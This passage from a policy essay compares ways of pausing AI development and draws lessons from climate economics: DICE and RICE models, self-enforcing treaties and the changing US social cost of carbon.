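That argument works without the planner's cutoff, but it requires an assumption about how rivals react. If the reckless developer in the example had no competitor, the total risk would be 15%. The cautious developer's entry lowers it to 9%, provided the reckless one is no less careful than before. If competition made the reckless developer hurry and pushed its system's risk above 30%, the world would have been safer without the cautious developer.

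Even a firm that met both objections would lack the authority that the model simply gives to Jones's planner.

### Three ways to pause

In Bostrom's timing models, a six-month pause has the same value however it comes about, but in his policy discussion he distinguishes three ways a pause could come about, with different side effects.

| Route | Main advantage | Main danger | When the pause ends |
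|---|---|---|---|
| The leading developer uses up its lead | Needs no regulator or treaty | The lead may be too short | When a rival catches up |
| One government imposes a moratorium | Can last longer and bind every firm in the country | Work may move abroad or into the military | When the government lifts it, perhaps too late |
| Countries agree on a prohibition | With inspections, can cover military projects too | It may become permanent or require oppressive enforcement | When the countries agree to end it |

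Bostrom finds the first route relatively attractive because it causes few of these problems and ends by itself. A rival that caught up might also agree to stop if the case for caution was clear. This route corresponds to the large lead in the example of the cautious developer. When developers are close together, it offers little time, and a pause may let a less careful developer win.

A government could hold back all its domestic firms at once. But if it exempted national security, development might move into military projects with less public oversight, and a group of officials might use AI to seize power. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it grows out of a political movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. He adds that a rule allowing launches once systems met safety standards might be better in theory, but that officials would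 struggle to define the standards precisely.

A worldwide ban could prevent AI development from moving elsewhere, but if it lasted too long, no country would be left to continue the work. Without strict enforcement, development would continue in secret or in the least cooperative states. Bostrom sees more promise in limited agreements. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced and close to building dangerous systems, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

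Any of these pauses could come too early and make people less willing to pause again when it mattered. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, so that AI then advanced in a sudden and more dangerous leap. Bostrom acknowledges that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause might attract more money for safety work.

His list of a moratorium's dangers would be more useful if he compared them with the dangers of a race. Racing can also push AI into military projects and intensify the rivalry between states. A moratorium that carried some of these risks could still be better than the race it replaced.

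His own advice to build quickly and then pause is also risky if only the first half is followed. Competition already pushes developers to build quickly. If it also prevents the pause, the world gets a dangerous system sooner, without the safety work planned for the pause that justified hurrying.

### What happened to the climate optimum

In the early 1990s, the economist William Nordhaus built DICE (the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which treats the world as a single economy. Its planner weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming and chooses the path with the highest welfare. The model yields a *social cost of carbon*, the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Along the planner's path, the optimal carbon tax equals this cost.

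In 1996, Nordhaus and Zili Yang divided the world into regions in a model called RICE (the Regional Integrated model of Climate and the Economy). They compared three cases: no climate policy, the planner's optimum (in which the regions cooperated), and rivalry (in which each region chose what was best for itself). Cooperating regions cut emissions much more than regions acting alone, though rich countries could be the main losers from cooperation.

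Suppose a tonne of emissions does $190 of damage, spread equally over ten regions. A planner would make any cut that cost less than $190 a tonne, while a region acting alone would make only those that cost less than $19, its own share of the damage.

A planner for a world divided into regions must also decide how to weigh rich and poor. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) compares a planner who adds up everyone's utility with one who uses *Negishi weights*, which give poorer people's utility less weight so that the planner has no reason to redistribute income. The first planner chooses a higher worldwide carbon price than the second only if poorer nations want a higher price than richer ones do. The earlier example of a rich and a poor country follows the same pattern, since the poorer country wanted more AI and so did the planner who added up utility.

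#### Treaties that enforce themselves

The economist Scott Barrett asked in 1994 which environmental treaties could survive without a world government. He called a treaty *self-enforcing* if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. He found that such treaties attract many members mainly when cooperation achieves little more than countries would achieve on their own.

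A small example of the kind Barrett analysed shows why. There are ten identical countries, and each unit of emissions cut is worth 1 to every country. Cutting q units costs a country q²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit. Treaty members count the benefit to one another, so each member of a three-country treaty cuts 3 units.

| Members of the treaty | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
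|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – |

A country that left the treaty of ten would get 81.5 instead of 50, because the other nine would still be making large cuts. A member of a four-country treaty could also gain by leaving, getting 15.5 instead of 14, so that treaty shrinks to three. At that size, nobody gains by leaving, but the treaty achieves only 12% of the benefit of full cooperation.

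Treaties can do better if they change these payoffs. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stay outside it. An AI treaty could similarly deny advanced chips to countries that refused to join, as long as the countries that make the chips belonged to it.

#### The social cost of carbon in American law

The United States used the planner's calculation more narrowly. From 2010, federal agencies used a common social cost of carbon to judge whether a proposed rule, such as a limit on car emissions, was worth its cost. The dates and most of the values below come from the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases (Carbon Dioxide, Methane, Nitrous Oxide)* (2017), a tracker the programme keeps up to date. The figure for the first Trump administration comes from an article by the journalist Lisa Friedman.

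| Period | Dollars per tonne | Damage counted |
|---|---|---|
| Obama administration, 2016 | 36 | Worldwide |
| First Trump administration | Under 5 | United States only |
| Biden administration, 2021 | 51 | Worldwide |
| Environmental Protection Agency, 2023 | 190 | Worldwide |
| Second Trump administration, from May 2025 | No common value | United States only, unless the law requires more |

Part of the variation comes from the discount rate. The 2023 estimate used a rate of about 2%, while the first Trump administration used 3% and 7%. Damage of $1,000 that occurs in 100 years is worth $138 today at 2% and about $1 at 7%.

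The other main dispute was over whether to count damage outside the United States. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that Americans bear the cost of American rules, so the government should show them how much the United States would gain. *Think Global* defended the worldwide figure partly on grounds of reciprocity, since the United States benefits when other countries take account of the harm they do to it.

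Even a selfish government can benefit from using the worldwide figure if other countries reciprocate. If the United States suffers a tenth of the $190 of damage from each tonne, it gains $19 from each tonne cut anywhere. Cutting a tonne for $50 would still pay for itself if it led other countries to cut about 1.6 tonnes more. *Which Social Cost of Carbon?* (Kotchen 2016) identifies conditions under which counting worldwide damage is in a country's own interest.

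The abstract of the published version, *Which Social Cost of Carbon?* (2018), also describes a "strategic" value, which is the value a country would most like every country to use. It is always higher than the damage to that country alone, but may be above or below the worldwide damage. Countries therefore have reason to want a common value above their domestic ones, but they disagree about what it should be, and the result depends on how they decide collectively. Even domestic damage is hard to calculate. Early estimates multiplied the worldwide figure by the American share of world GDP, which, as Resources for the Future points out, leaves out effects such as migration and political instability abroad.

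President Trump disbanded the group responsible for the common estimate in January 2025. In May, White House official Clark (2025) told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* to consider greenhouse gases only as far as the law required. When a court required an agency to measure emissions, the agency was not to put a dollar value on the damage, because Clark considered the uncertainties too great.

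Estimates of the damage are unsettled. Adding ocean damage to a regional model descended from RICE raised the social cost of carbon from $51 to $97, according to Eos' *With the Ocean Included, the Social Cost of Carbon Doubles*. Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher* describes a 2026 report that found damage could be up to four times earlier estimates. But leaving out an uncertain harm in effect values it at zero. In 2007, a federal appeals court rejected a fuel economy rule because the regulator had not considered the cost of carbon.

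The Environmental Protection Agency went further in February 2026 and repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with the vehicle emission standards that relied on it. EPA's *What They Are Saying* (2026) claims savings of more than $1.3 trillion. The agency's own analysis found that the costs of the repeal would exceed those savings, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*. Opponents have challenged the repeal in court. The United States also withdrew from the United Nations climate convention in early 2026, according to the World Resources Institute's *EPA Repeals Legal Basis for Regulating Greenhouse Gases*.

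### What carries over from climate to AI

The social cost of carbon affected regulations for about 15 years even though there was no world planner to impose it, so an estimate of AI's danger might do the same. If a new government rejected that estimate, it could also disappear as quickly as the social cost of carbon did. An estimate written into a statute would probably last longer than one that depended on a president's orders.

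People would also argue again over whether to count domestic or worldwide damage. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so an agency that counted only American deaths would leave out about 96% of the deaths in a human extinction. But domestic damage alone could justify more caution about AI than about carbon. An extra tonne of emissions does the United States a few dollars of harm, while Jones's case for spending 1% of GDP on AI safety counts only Americans.

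Cooperation is easier to sustain on AI than on climate change in one respect, because only a few countries matter. In the treaty example, two countries on their own could sustain full cooperation, since each would get 2 as a member and only 1.5 if it left. The treaty holds because a country that leaves also loses its partner's cuts. In an AI treaty, that loss would again depend on the partner detecting the departure quickly.

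A tax or treaty on AI would lack a unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, which does the same harm whoever emits it. The closest equivalent is the amount of computing power a developer uses, but one large training run may produce a harmless weather model and another of the same size a dangerous agent. Better algorithms also let developers build the same system with less computing power, so a fixed limit would allow more danger each year.

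AI also lacks a smooth damage curve. Climate damage mostly grows as the planet warms, although abrupt changes are possible, and economists can revise their estimates as they observe the damage. The harm from more capable AI could stay close to zero up to some threshold and then become total, and AI developers do not know where that threshold would be. In experiments that Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published in 2012, groups of volunteers usually cooperated to avoid a catastrophe when they knew the threshold that would trigger it, and usually failed when they did not.

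The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a limit on quantity works better than a tax when a small excess does much more harm than it saves in costs. For AI, this favours limits and licences over a price on computing power. A regulator would still have to set the limit without knowing how close the danger was.
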